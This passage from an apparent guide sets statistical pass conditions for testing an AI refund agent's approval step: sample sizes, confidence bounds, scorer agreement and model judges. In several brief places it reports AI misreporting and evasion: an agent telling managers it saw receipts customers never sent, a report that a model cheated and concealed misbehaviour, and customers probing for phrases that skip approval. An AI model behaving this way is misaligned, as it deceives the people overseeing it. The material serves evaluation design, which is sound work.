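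A pass condition that uses "95% confidence" also needs to specify whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. With one failure in 100, the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.7%, but the top of the two-sided 95% interval is about 5.4%, so if the limit is 5%, one reviewer could pass the control and another fail it. The simplest fix is to calculate the acceptance number beforehand and print it next to the formula: "for a sample of 100, pass with no more than one failure." A reviewer can apply that without calculating anything, and it also removes any ambiguity between "at most" and "fewer than".

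### These cases, or all the cases like them

Suppose the reviewer writes 200 refund requests and runs each one five times. The agent skips approval every time on six of the requests and never on the other 194. The failure rate on these 200 requests is 3%, and running them again would probably give the same result. But the retailer's customers will send other requests. If the 200 are a random draw from all the requests customers might send, six failures give a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 5.8% on the failure rate for that wider set. The agent therefore passes if the 5% limit applies to the failure rate on the tested requests, but fails if it applies to the upper bound for the wider set.

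Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of test questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. They analysed 22 language models on three well-known benchmarks. A plain average often gives much the same estimate for both quantities, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because its uncertainty comes from the choice of questions as well as from the model's varying answers to the same question. Only the varying answers contribute to the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

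The retailer would therefore need new requests to learn much more about the wider set, because running the same 200 fifty times each would mostly add information about those 200. If the reviewer chose the 200 by hand, because they seemed interesting or were easy to write, no formula can justify a claim about the wider set.

A pass condition has to state whether it covers only a fixed set of cases or also predicts performance on others. Sometimes the fixed set is the right choice. After an incident, a retailer might keep a list of 30 requests that once fooled the agent and require every new version to handle all 30 properly. The result applies only to those requests. The same distinction matters when a test uses existing records. A program that checks all 4,000 of last quarter's refunds gives the exact failure rate for that quarter, but only an estimate for the next one, and a buyer who reads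 "the approval step passed" will probably take it as a prediction.

### Severe failures and failures nobody foresaw

A limit on the failure rate doesn't account for how serious each failure is. Researchers at Princeton University point out that a few disastrous failures can make a system less acceptable than another whose failures are frequent but do no harm. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the average. For a verdict, a separate limit on severe failures is easier to apply than a weight for each failure. To set weights, the retailer would have to decide how many $510 refunds equal one of $40,000, and reviewers would argue about the answer.

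A rule that forbids any unapproved refund above $10,000 needs its own sample. If 40 of the 4,000 refunds were above that amount, a random sample of 100 would contain one of them on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. The rule means little unless the reviewer checks all 40.

This definition still covers only the failures the retailer thought of, and making it more exact makes other problems easier to miss. Every refund in the sample could have a valid approval from an authorised manager, made before payment, even though in several conversations the agent told the manager it had seen a receipt that the customer never sent. There would be no failures under the written definition, but anyone reading those conversations would conclude that the approval step is close to worthless, because the managers were approving refunds on false information.

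It is better to look for surprises separately, and to state beforehand what happens if the reviewer finds one, than to loosen the definition. A looser definition would bring back the disagreements that exact wording is meant to prevent. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes a NIST programme that combines ordinary model testing with red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and field tests on human users. NIST's Przybocki told the outlet that these can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". METR similarly reported, besides GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, that the model had cheated and concealed misbehaviour. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model, whatever its score.

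The retailer could add a clause like this to its pass condition: "If the reviewer finds that an event outside the failure definition cost the company more than $10,000 or exposed a customer's data, the reviewer suspends the pass. A second reviewer, who did not run the test, decides within ten working days whether to withdraw the pass. The report includes the original verdict, the finding and the reasons for the decision." The false receipts would trigger this clause if they led to more than $10,000 in refunds.

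This clause gives reviewers back some of the discretion that the rest of the rule took away, but two restrictions limit this discretion. Reviewers can use the clause to withdraw a pass but never to rescue a control that failed, and they can invoke it only for serious harm, not for the mere discovery of a fault. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. A reviewer who searches any complex system for long enough will find a fault, so a clause that any fault could trigger would fail every control whose reviewer was diligent.

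Some judgement is still needed, because two people may disagree about whether a lie to a manager "cost" the company the whole refund or only the part it should not have paid. But readers can see both the result based on the count and the decision that overrode it. For the next test, the retailer can expand its definition of failure to include false statements to approvers.

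## Checking that people and models score the cases alike

Suppose the retailer now also counts a refund as a failure if the agent told the approver something untrue about it before the approval. The company keeps both the customer's conversation and the agent's message to the approver, so a scorer has all the records needed. But these cases can't be decided from timestamps, so somebody has to read the records, and two readers can apply even an exact rule differently.

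Say a customer uploads a blurred photo and the agent tells the approver that the customer has provided a receipt. One scorer flags this as untrue because nobody could make out a receipt in the photo. Another lets it pass because the customer did send something and called it a receipt. In a second case, everything the agent wrote is accurate, but it left out that the customer had already received a refund on the same order.

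Scorers also miss things. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand and must get the customer's explicit confirmation before placing one. Two people independently checked the same 80 conversations for defects. One flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one person had caught a genuine defect that the other had missed. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that annotators sometimes changed their own judgment when they reread a case.

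### A pilot before the test

A pilot shows the retailer how much its scorers disagree before a verdict depends on their labels. Two scorers label the same transcripts without seeing each other's labels, then discuss every disagreement. If the rubric (the written scoring instructions) didn't settle a case, they add wording such as "leaving out an earlier refund on the same order counts as a false statement".

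Next, both scorers apply the revised rubric to new transcripts. If they relabelled the old ones, they would agree partly because they remembered the discussion. None of the pilot transcripts should come from the sample for the real test, or the scorers would be fitting the rubric to the same cases it will be used to score.

If a model also labels the cases, people should not see its labels before assigning their own. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's verdict, and that seeing the verdict pulls people towards it. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report a test of AI agents in nine languages, run jointly by government bodies. After feedback from an earlier round, they moved the models' labels off the main scoring sheet, although annotators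 could still consult them.

Seah and colleagues also found that some annotators forced every case into a pass or a fail, while others often chose "NA". They advise settling ambiguities in the tasks early, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Calibrating the scorers can change the results considerably. In the pilot of its ARIA testing programme, NIST (2025) asked annotators whether an application had violated its guardrails. Before calibration, 111 of their 741 answers were "unable to determine", and 29% of the definite answers were "yes". In the calibrated results, no answers were "unable to determine" and 18% were "yes". But these results contain only 267 answers, so some of the drop in the share of "yes" answers may come from which cases remained.

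### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases that two scorers label the same way. Suppose the retailer's scorers both read the same 300 new transcripts. Each flags six failures, three of which the other also flags.

| | Second scorer flags | Second scorer passes |
|---|---|---|
| First scorer flags | 3 | 3 |
| First scorer passes | 3 | 291 |

They agree on 294 of the 300 transcripts, or 98%, which is only about two percentage points more than if each had flagged six at random. In that case, the chance that both would flag a given transcript is 0.02 × 0.02 and the chance that both would pass it is 0.98 × 0.98, so they would agree on 0.9608 of the transcripts on average, or about 96%.

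Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the scorers' agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

A well-known weakness of kappa is that it can be low when failures are rare, even if the scorers almost always agree. If each scorer had flagged 150 of the 300 transcripts and they had still disagreed on only six, raw agreement would again be 98%, but kappa would be 0.96. Kappa can even fall to zero between scorers who hardly ever disagree. This happened in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, on kinds of task where both the people and the model scorer failed almost every run, although raw agreement was above 87%. If neither scorer flags anything, kappa is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

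*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap from a check of whether models scored the same response alike in six languages. One model's safety labels matched 98.67% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two sets of labels, was only 0.09. The paper reports both figures because either can mislead when nearly all the labels are the same.

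The retailer should still take its kappa of 0.49 seriously, because the test counts failures and each scorer confirmed only half of the failures the other found. It should therefore report the four counts in the table, along with raw agreement, kappa and the agreement on failures (3 of each scorer's 6, or 50%).

The report should also give an interval for kappa. With so few failures, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so whether the scorers met a minimum of 0.6 would depend largely on chance. Zhang and colleagues' two annotators had 90% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.61, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.83. The retailer can narrow the interval by adding known failures to the pilot, but changing the mix of cases tends to raise kappa by itself. The report should therefore also state how common failures were, because kappa means little without that information.

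### How scorer error changes the failure rate

Suppose 40 of the retailer's 4,000 large refunds are failures, a rate of 1%. A scorer that catches 80% of failures flags 32 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the 3,960 successes, that adds about 79. The scorer then reports about 111 failures, or 2.8%, and roughly 70% of its flags are false, even though it labels about 98% of the refunds correctly. Missed failures lower the reported rate and false flags raise it, but there are so many more successes than failures that the scorer makes about 79 false flags and only 8 misses.

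If the reviewer knows both error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate:

true failure rate = (reported rate − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

For the refunds, this is (2.78% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language models used as scorers and estimates their error rates from cases that people have labelled. The formula only makes sense if the scorer is more likely to flag a failure than a success.

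The reviewer never knows the error rates exactly, and when failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the false-flag rate. If the reviewer estimates the false-flag rate at 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected failure rate becomes 1.6%. At 2.5% it becomes 0.4%, and at 3% it is negative. To estimate a false-flag rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, people would have to label about 3,000 successes. That is three in four of the quarter's refunds, so they might as well score them all.

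Published studies have had the same problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one error rate on one of its datasets from only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected values were negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the scorer wrongly flagged 3 of 94 cases, so the correction is valid only for reported rates of at least 3.2%. For lower rates, the researchers set the estimate to zero, which a careless reader could mistake for a clean result.

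The correction also assumes that the scorer makes errors at the same rates in the test as in the labelled cases. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing the error rates for a different model relies on this assumption. A retailer that measured its scorer's error rates on last year's agent should measure them again on the current one. The formula also treats the human labels as correct, although people miss failures too.

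Missed failures also make a clean sample less reassuring. With a perfect scorer, 299 cases without a failure are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. If the scorer catches only 80% of failures, it flags 0.8% of cases when the true rate is 1%, and the reviewer needs 373 clean cases for the same confidence.

That figure assumes no false flags. If the scorer wrongly flags 2% of successes, even a perfect control would complete 373 cases without a flag in only about one in 1,900 tests. The simplest remedy is for a person to read every flagged case and remove the false flags, which here would mean reading seven or eight transcripts. This doesn't catch failures that the scorer missed, because nobody rereads the cases it passed, so the reviewer still needs the larger sample.

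### How well language models score safety outcomes

Researchers usually call a model that scores other models' output a judge, and many check its labels against people's. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) compared the majority vote of five models with that of three people on whether responses were harmful. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled responses without seeing the model's labels. *IndicSafe* (2026) had eighteen bilingual annotators check a model's labels in South Asian languages, and a senior reviewer decided the final labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) drew half its cases from responses the model had labelled unsafe and half from those it had labelled safe. The table lists these checks alongside the two government exercises.

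| Study | Scorer | Cases people labelled | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | Majority of five models | 500 responses | 89.6%, kappa 0.78 |
| *Single Canonical Prompts* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 responses, with extra unsafe ones | Kappa 0.86 |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | 3,000 responses | Kappa 0.64 on average |
| *Curriculum Learning* | GPT-4o-mini | 200 responses | 93% |
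| Vij and colleagues | One unnamed model | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, put to two models | 81% in the worst language, at least 95% in four |
| Seah and colleagues | Two unnamed models | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages, run on two agents | 64–85% for one, 59–77% for the other |

Several of these scorers are older models, and a reviewer today could use stronger ones. Their results still show why a single agreement figure isn't enough. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the model disagreed with people on only 14 of the 200 responses, but in 13 of those it had labelled an unsafe response safe. The paper describes its reported harm rates as mild underestimates, but 13 of the 100 responses that the model labelled safe were unsafe. If the model flagged 10% of a larger set as unsafe, and the same proportion of each label was wrong, the true harm rate would be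 about 22%.

Scoring an agent is harder because the scorer has to follow a series of actions. Seah and colleagues found that the models usually scored more leniently than people. Some agents began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People counted this as a failure because the agent had already done part of the task, while some models passed it because the agent hadn't finished. The same disagreement could arise if the refund agent prepares an unapproved payment and then stops.

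Models match human labels least well on responses to deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four safety scorers did only slightly better than chance on average. For some kinds of request, the scorers were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so agreement among a panel of models doesn't guarantee accuracy. But people labelled only responses that another automated scorer had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any scorer should get right.

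Of these systems, Zhang and colleagues' ordering agent is the most similar to the refund agent. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated pass/fail check flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. The correction formula doesn't help here because the check produced no flags to correct.

The model behind the check had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about defects in the confirmation step or the customer's cart. Its rubric covered only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those notes under tone of voice. The pass/fail check ignored the rubric scores anyway and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. This is one company's product, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. The retailer can guard against the same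 fault by running a few known failures through the whole process, from transcript to verdict.

### When a consistent scorer is wrong

Two runs of a scoring program agree perfectly, but the label they give can still be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real bug reports. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and a program runs the tests to decide whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

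OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems. OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions.

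In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the fix. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults. Faulty tests would be more common among problems that a strong model keeps failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set.

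The retailer could make the same mistake with a program that searches the approval log for the word "approved", which would fail a refund if the manager wrote "fine, go ahead". Simple programs can also pass cases that should fail. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, a program that searched for fixed phrases labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. Before the test, a person should read some cases the program fails and some it passes.

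People can also share an error if it comes from the rubric. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) studied how often models withhold medical information that a patient needs. It measured agreement between scorers on 100 responses using weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on a scale. The model scorer's kappa was 0.57 with one physician and 0.75 with another, and the physicians' kappa with each other was 0.58, so the model seemed as reliable as they were.

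A second model then scored responses using a more detailed procedure. It scored 551 responses as harmful omissions, and the first model had given 477 of those a harm score of zero. Gringras blames the rubric, which caps the harm score of a refusal that directs the patient to usable help. The second scorer was also a model, so its labels don't prove the first one wrong. But the physicians had used the same rubric as the first model, so their agreement with that model could not have exposed a fault in the rubric. The retailer could ask an experienced approver to read some transcripts without the rubric and mark any refund they would have denied if they had known the facts.

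### What to settle before the test

For a model scorer, the retailer should record the exact version, the full prompt, the rubric and settings such as temperature, which affects how much the model's answers vary. The pilot has to use all of these together. Seah and colleagues' first scoring prompt listed only ways to fail, and the model labelled some successful outcomes as failures.

The plan should also name an adjudicator to decide the final label when scorers disagree. The adjudicator should have neither scored the cases nor built the agent. The report should state how closely the scorers agreed before adjudication, because adjudication replaces conflicting labels with a single one.

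Because kappa is unstable when failures are rare, the retailer would do better to base its minimum on known failures. It could write: "The model must catch at least 45 of 50 known failures in the pilot. If it catches fewer, the retailer may revise the prompt once and try again with 50 new failures. If it misses the minimum again, two people score every case. In the test, the adjudicator reads every case that the model flags."

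A scorer that catches 45 of the 50 failures has, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 80%, the rate used to set the sample size of 373. Retries are limited because a weak scorer with unlimited attempts would eventually pass by luck. The 50 failures should include real ones from earlier quarters where possible, since invented lies to approvers are likely to be more blatant than the agent's own. If the vendor withdraws the model version before the test ends, the retailer has to repeat the pilot with the replacement.

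## Choosing a sample size that can reveal a failure rate that matters

The retailer now has an exact definition of failure and scorers who apply it in much the same way, but the 100 refunds and the 5% limit in its pass condition are still placeholders. Once the retailer decides which failure rate it can't accept and how sure it wants to be of catching a control that bad, a short calculation will give the sample size.

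### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a control fails in a share p of all cases. A case drawn at random is then a success with probability 1 − p, and if the reviewer draws n cases independently, the probability that none of them is a failure is

(1 − p)^n

With a failure rate of 5% and 25 refunds, this gives the 28% chance of a clean sample that made the retailer's first test so weak. To choose a sample size, the reviewer works backwards. They set p to the tolerable failure rate, decide how often they would put up with a clean sample from a control that bad (usually 5% of the time) and solve for n:

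(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a tolerable rate of 5%, n is −2.996 divided by −0.0513, or 58.4, which the reviewer rounds up to 59. Rounding down to 58 would leave a 5.1% chance of a false pass. If all 59 refunds comply, the reviewer can pass the control with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%. A control with a failure rate above 5% is even less likely to produce 59 compliant refunds, so the chance of a false pass never exceeds 5%.

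The table gives the number of cases, all of them successes, for several tolerable rates and confidence levels.

| Tolerable failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 3% | 76 | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more cases, while cutting the tolerable failure rate to a tenth requires about ten times as many. No sample size works for a tolerable rate of zero, so if the retailer insists that no large refund may ever go out unapproved, the reviewer has to check every refund.

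These numbers are minimums because they assume that the scorer misses no failures and that the cases are independent. A set of near-identical refund requests provides less information than the same number of independent cases.

### What a clean sample still allows

The same formula also shows how high a control's failure rate could plausibly be after a clean sample. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n times p is about 3. A clean sample of n cases therefore leaves a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out formally in 1983. For example, 100 clean cases leave a bound of about 3%, and 1,000 leave about 0.3%.

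The exact figure comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, which also works when the sample contains failures. For k failures in n cases, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer failures 5% of the time. If k is zero, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 25 clean refunds, the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 11.3%, and the rule of three gives 12%. The rule of three is always slightly too high, which is safer than being too low. A failure rate of 11.3% would mean about 450 unapproved refunds last quarter, and the reviewer who passed the control on this sample can't rule that out at 95% confidence. One failure among the 25 would have raised the bound to 17.6%.

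A report that gives only the observed rate, "0% failures", doesn't show how few cases the reviewer checked or how high the failure rate could be. One more line shows both: "No failures in 25 refunds, so the failure rate could be as high as 11.3%."

### Allowing some failures

An acceptance number of zero gives the required confidence with the smallest sample, but a single failure then fails the control. A retailer that expects occasional failures from a sound control can draw a larger sample and set a higher acceptance number.

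If the rule allows one failure, the control passes when the sample contains no failures or one. The chance of exactly one is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n cases could be the one that fails. With a failure rate of 5% and 93 cases, the chance of no failures is about 0.85% and the chance of exactly one is about 4.15%. The control therefore has about a 5% chance of passing, roughly the same as with 59 cases and no failures allowed.

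| Failures allowed | Cases for a tolerable rate of 5% | Highest observed rate that passes | Cases for a tolerable rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 2.0% | 773 |

With a 5% limit on the failure rate, each additional failure the test allows adds about 30 cases to the required sample. The observed failure rate must also be well below 5% for the control to pass.

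A test needs many more cases when a control's expected failure rate is close to the highest rate the auditor will tolerate. *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), gives sample sizes for a tolerable rate of 5% and 95% confidence. An auditor who expects a 1% failure rate needs 93 cases, while 2% calls for 181 and 3% for 361. AICPA includes the largest sizes as illustrations and doesn't claim that they are worth the cost.

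Every row of the table protects equally well against passing a control that fails at the tolerable rate. The rows differ in how much testing they require and in how often a good control would fail the test, which takes a separate calculation.

### How financial auditors use the same arithmetic

Auditors of US federal agencies look up sample sizes in the US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026). Its table for controls that operate more often than weekly assumes 90% confidence and a tolerable failure rate of 5%.

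| Sample size | Failures allowed at a tolerable rate of 5% | Failures allowed at a tolerable rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 1 |
| 78 | 1 | 4 |
| 105 | 2 | 6 |
| 132 | 3 | 8 |
| 158 | 4 | 10 |

The 45 comes from the zero-failure rule. For 90% confidence, the reviewer replaces 0.05 with 0.10, and ln(0.10) / ln(0.95) is 44.9, which rounds up to 45. A control that fails 5% of the time passes 45 cases in a row 9.9% of the time. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2001) had the same five rows, so auditors have used these figures for at least 25 years.

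The last column applies when an auditor planned to rely heavily on a control and the sample contains more failures than the 5% limit allows. One failure in 45 leaves a 90% upper bound of about 8.4%, which is above 5% but below 10%, so the auditor may still rely on the control to a moderate degree. With two failures, the auditor must conclude that the control doesn't work. The consequences of all three possible outcomes are fixed before anyone looks at a case.

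Once the failures exceed the acceptance number, the control fails the test whatever the remaining cases show, and GAO lets the auditor decide whether to stop. Testing the remaining cases can still be worthwhile if somebody needs an estimate of the failure rate. But an auditor who thinks a larger sample would have passed can't add cases and look up the new total, because the table is valid only for a sample size chosen at the start.

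Two of the manual's numbers are off by one. With one failure allowed, it lists 78 cases, but the exact minimum is 77, as in the 1983 guide. The extra case does no harm. For tests of whether an agency has obeyed a law or contract, GAO lists a minimum of 58 cases at 95% confidence with no failures. The formula gives 59, and 58 cases without a failure give only 94.9% confidence. That difference is acceptable for auditors, but a retailer that writes "95% confidence" into its pass condition should use 59.

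The confidence level is a better reason not to copy the table. GAO considers 90% generally enough for a control because the auditor also checks the transactions themselves, interviews staff and watches the process. For tests of legal compliance, its manual suggests 80% confidence if the agency's controls work and 95% if they don't. In both cases, the auditor can accept lower confidence from the sample when other evidence supports the conclusion. 95% is therefore a more sensible minimum for a reviewer whose only evidence about the refund agent is the sample.

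Six of the seven UK audit firms in the FRC review take their sample sizes for controls at least partly from the AICPA guide, and the seventh doesn't use a statistical model at all. By the formula, 25 items with no failures rule out a failure rate of 8.8% or more at 90% confidence, and 40 items with one failure rule out 9.4% or more. Two of the firms let teams move from 25 items to 40, which means testing 15 more items in order to allow one failure with almost the same protection.

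The extremes are much further apart. Ten clean items rule out only failure rates of 20.6% or more, whereas 60 rule out rates of 3.8% or more. According to the FRC, firms use the smallest samples when the control is low-risk and the auditor needs little assurance from it, and the largest when, for example, the auditor will test only one control over a particular risk. That may well be reasonable, but a reader who knows only that the control "passed" can't tell how many items were tested.

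### Small populations and fixed percentages

The formula treats the population as endless, so that drawing one case doesn't affect the next. In a small population it does. Suppose the retailer made only 100 large refunds and 5 of them lacked approval. Each approved refund the reviewer draws leaves a higher share of failures among those that remain, so the sample finds one sooner. The chance that a sample of 45 misses all five is

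(55 × 54 × 53 × 52 × 51) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96)

which is about 4.6%. The numerator counts the ways to place the five failures among the 55 refunds outside the sample, and the denominator counts the ways to place them anywhere. So 45 cases give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, where the ordinary formula would require 59. (This 45 has nothing to do with the 45 in the auditors' table, which comes from a lower confidence level.)

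The reduction in sample size disappears quickly as the population grows. With 4,000 refunds, the reviewer needs 58 cases instead of 59. GAO says the effect is generally small unless the sample is more than 10% of the population. If the retailer made only 20 large refunds and one lacked approval, the reviewer would have to check 19 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, and might as well check all 20.

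"Test 10% of the refunds" is a poor rule because a larger population hardly changes the sample size needed. The table shows how the rule performs when 5% of refunds lack approval.

| Large refunds in the population | Refunds in a 10% sample | Chance that the sample misses every failure | Refunds needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 58% | 45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.4% | 57 |
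| 4,000 | 400 | Less than one in a billion | 58 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | Practically zero | 59 |

A small shop would miss the problem more often than not, while a large one would read thousands of records it didn't need. A sample's precision depends mainly on how many cases it contains and very little on its share of the population, even though the percentage rule feels fair because the large shop does more work.

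For the same reason, a reviewer who wants separate verdicts can't divide one sample among them. If the retailer switched models halfway through the quarter and wants a verdict on each, the reviewer needs 58 refunds from each half, or 116 in all. GAO applies the same principle to an organisation with several offices. If the auditor decides the offices are separate populations, each gets its own sample and conclusion.

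A small population reduces the required sample size only when the conclusion is about that population. A reviewer who checks 45 of last quarter's 100 refunds and finds no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5 of those 100 lacked approval. To put a 5% upper limit on how often the agent will skip approval in future, the reviewer still needs 59 cases with no failures. Even checking all 100 refunds and finding no failures leaves an upper bound of about 3% on the agent's failure rate.

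### Setting the tolerable rate

All of these sample sizes depend on the tolerable failure rate, which statistics can't determine. It has to be chosen by considering how much harm a failure would do and how many times the control will be used. A failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures over a million uses. That might be fine for a control that stops a chatbot from offering an expired discount code, but it would be intolerable for one that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent.

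A practical way to set the rate is to divide the number of failures the organisation could tolerate over some period by the number of uses in that period. Suppose the retailer finds from old refund requests that staff turn down about one in five large ones. If the average large refund is $750, an unapproved refund costs the retailer about $150 on average, because four out of five would have been approved anyway. The retailer decides it can lose $30,000 a quarter this way. That is 200 unapproved refunds, or 5% of 4,000, so it needs 59 cases with no failures, or 93 with at most one.

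If the agent took over the company's other brands and paid 40,000 large refunds a quarter, the same $30,000 would allow a failure rate of only 0.5%, and the reviewer would need 598 clean cases. Even with the same control, ten times as many uses would mean ten times as many failures at any given rate. The retailer should therefore write the expected number of uses next to the tolerable rate, so that somebody notices when the rate is out of date.

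The $150 could also be wrong, because it is accurate only if the refunds that skip approval are a typical mix. If customers discover that a certain phrase gets the agent to pay without asking, the people who use it will mostly be those whose requests staff would have refused, and each failure will cost closer to $750. The retailer's separate rule for refunds above $10,000 limits the losses from the largest refunds, but the 5% is worth reconsidering if there is any sign that customers are probing the agent.

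Putting the rule of three together with this division gives a rough formula:

clean cases needed ≈ 3 × number of uses / number of failures that would be too many

The reviewer needs about 3,000 clean cases if 1,000 failures in a million uses would be too many, about 300,000 if ten would be too many, and three million if a single failure would be too many. Three million is more than the number of times anyone will use the control.

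Auditors set the tolerable rate by how much they intend to rely on the control. AICPA's illustrative ranges are 2% to 7% for substantial reliance, 6% to 12% for moderate reliance and 11% to 20% for little reliance. An auditor who doesn't plan to rely on a control has no reason to test it. The rates can be this high because a control failure doesn't always cause an error in the accounts. AICPA points out that a payment without a recorded approval can still be correct.

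The auditors' argument for 5% also applies to the refund agent, because most unapproved refunds were owed to the customer. It doesn't apply to a filter on dangerous instructions, where the failure is itself the harm and the people who benefit from failures are actively looking for them.

A test can also pass easily because its limit is loose. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a program that monitors a simulated decision-making system and flags components that seem faulty. They wanted to know how often it would flag a healthy component. Before the run they fixed a pass condition, which was that the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of false flags had to be at most 20%. The program flagged none of 20 healthy components, which gives a bound of 13.9%, so it passed. (The simulated system has 24 components, but four never produced enough data to be judged, and the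 result doesn't cover them.)

Zhu and Chang set the limit beforehand, compared it with the bound rather than the observed rate of zero, and described the result as bounded risk rather than zero risk. The retailer should copy all three practices. One false flag in 20 would have raised the bound to 21.6% and failed the program. But 14 clean components would have been enough to meet the 20% limit, while a 5% limit would have required 59. The plan labeled this outcome "safety confirmed", which sounds much stronger than "fewer than one in five". Zhu and Chang say that the 20% limit is a tolerance for this one experiment, not a general standard.

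### When failures are too rare to sample

Some controls must fail so rarely that nobody can draw a sample large enough to test them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates where this happens for safety tests of language models, in which a tester sends harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. The table shows how often a model with a given rate of harmful answers would complete the test without giving one.

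| True rate of harmful answers | 250 requests | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 10,000 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company's research lab, so its numbers are worth checking. They come from the formula (1 − p)^n, and recalculating them gives the same results. But the harmful-answer rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured them for the most dangerous kinds of request.

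To keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, a tester needs 299 clean answers for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000, 29,956 for 1 in 10,000 and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000. Kaur compares these numbers with the sizes of eight published sets of test requests and questions. Seven are large enough for the 1-in-100 rate, but even the largest, with 2,100 items, is too small for 1 in 1,000. Kaur compares only size, because some of the sets measure other things, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, still rules out rates above about 1 in 174. Kaur recommends that laboratories report this bound and not just the absence of harmful answers.

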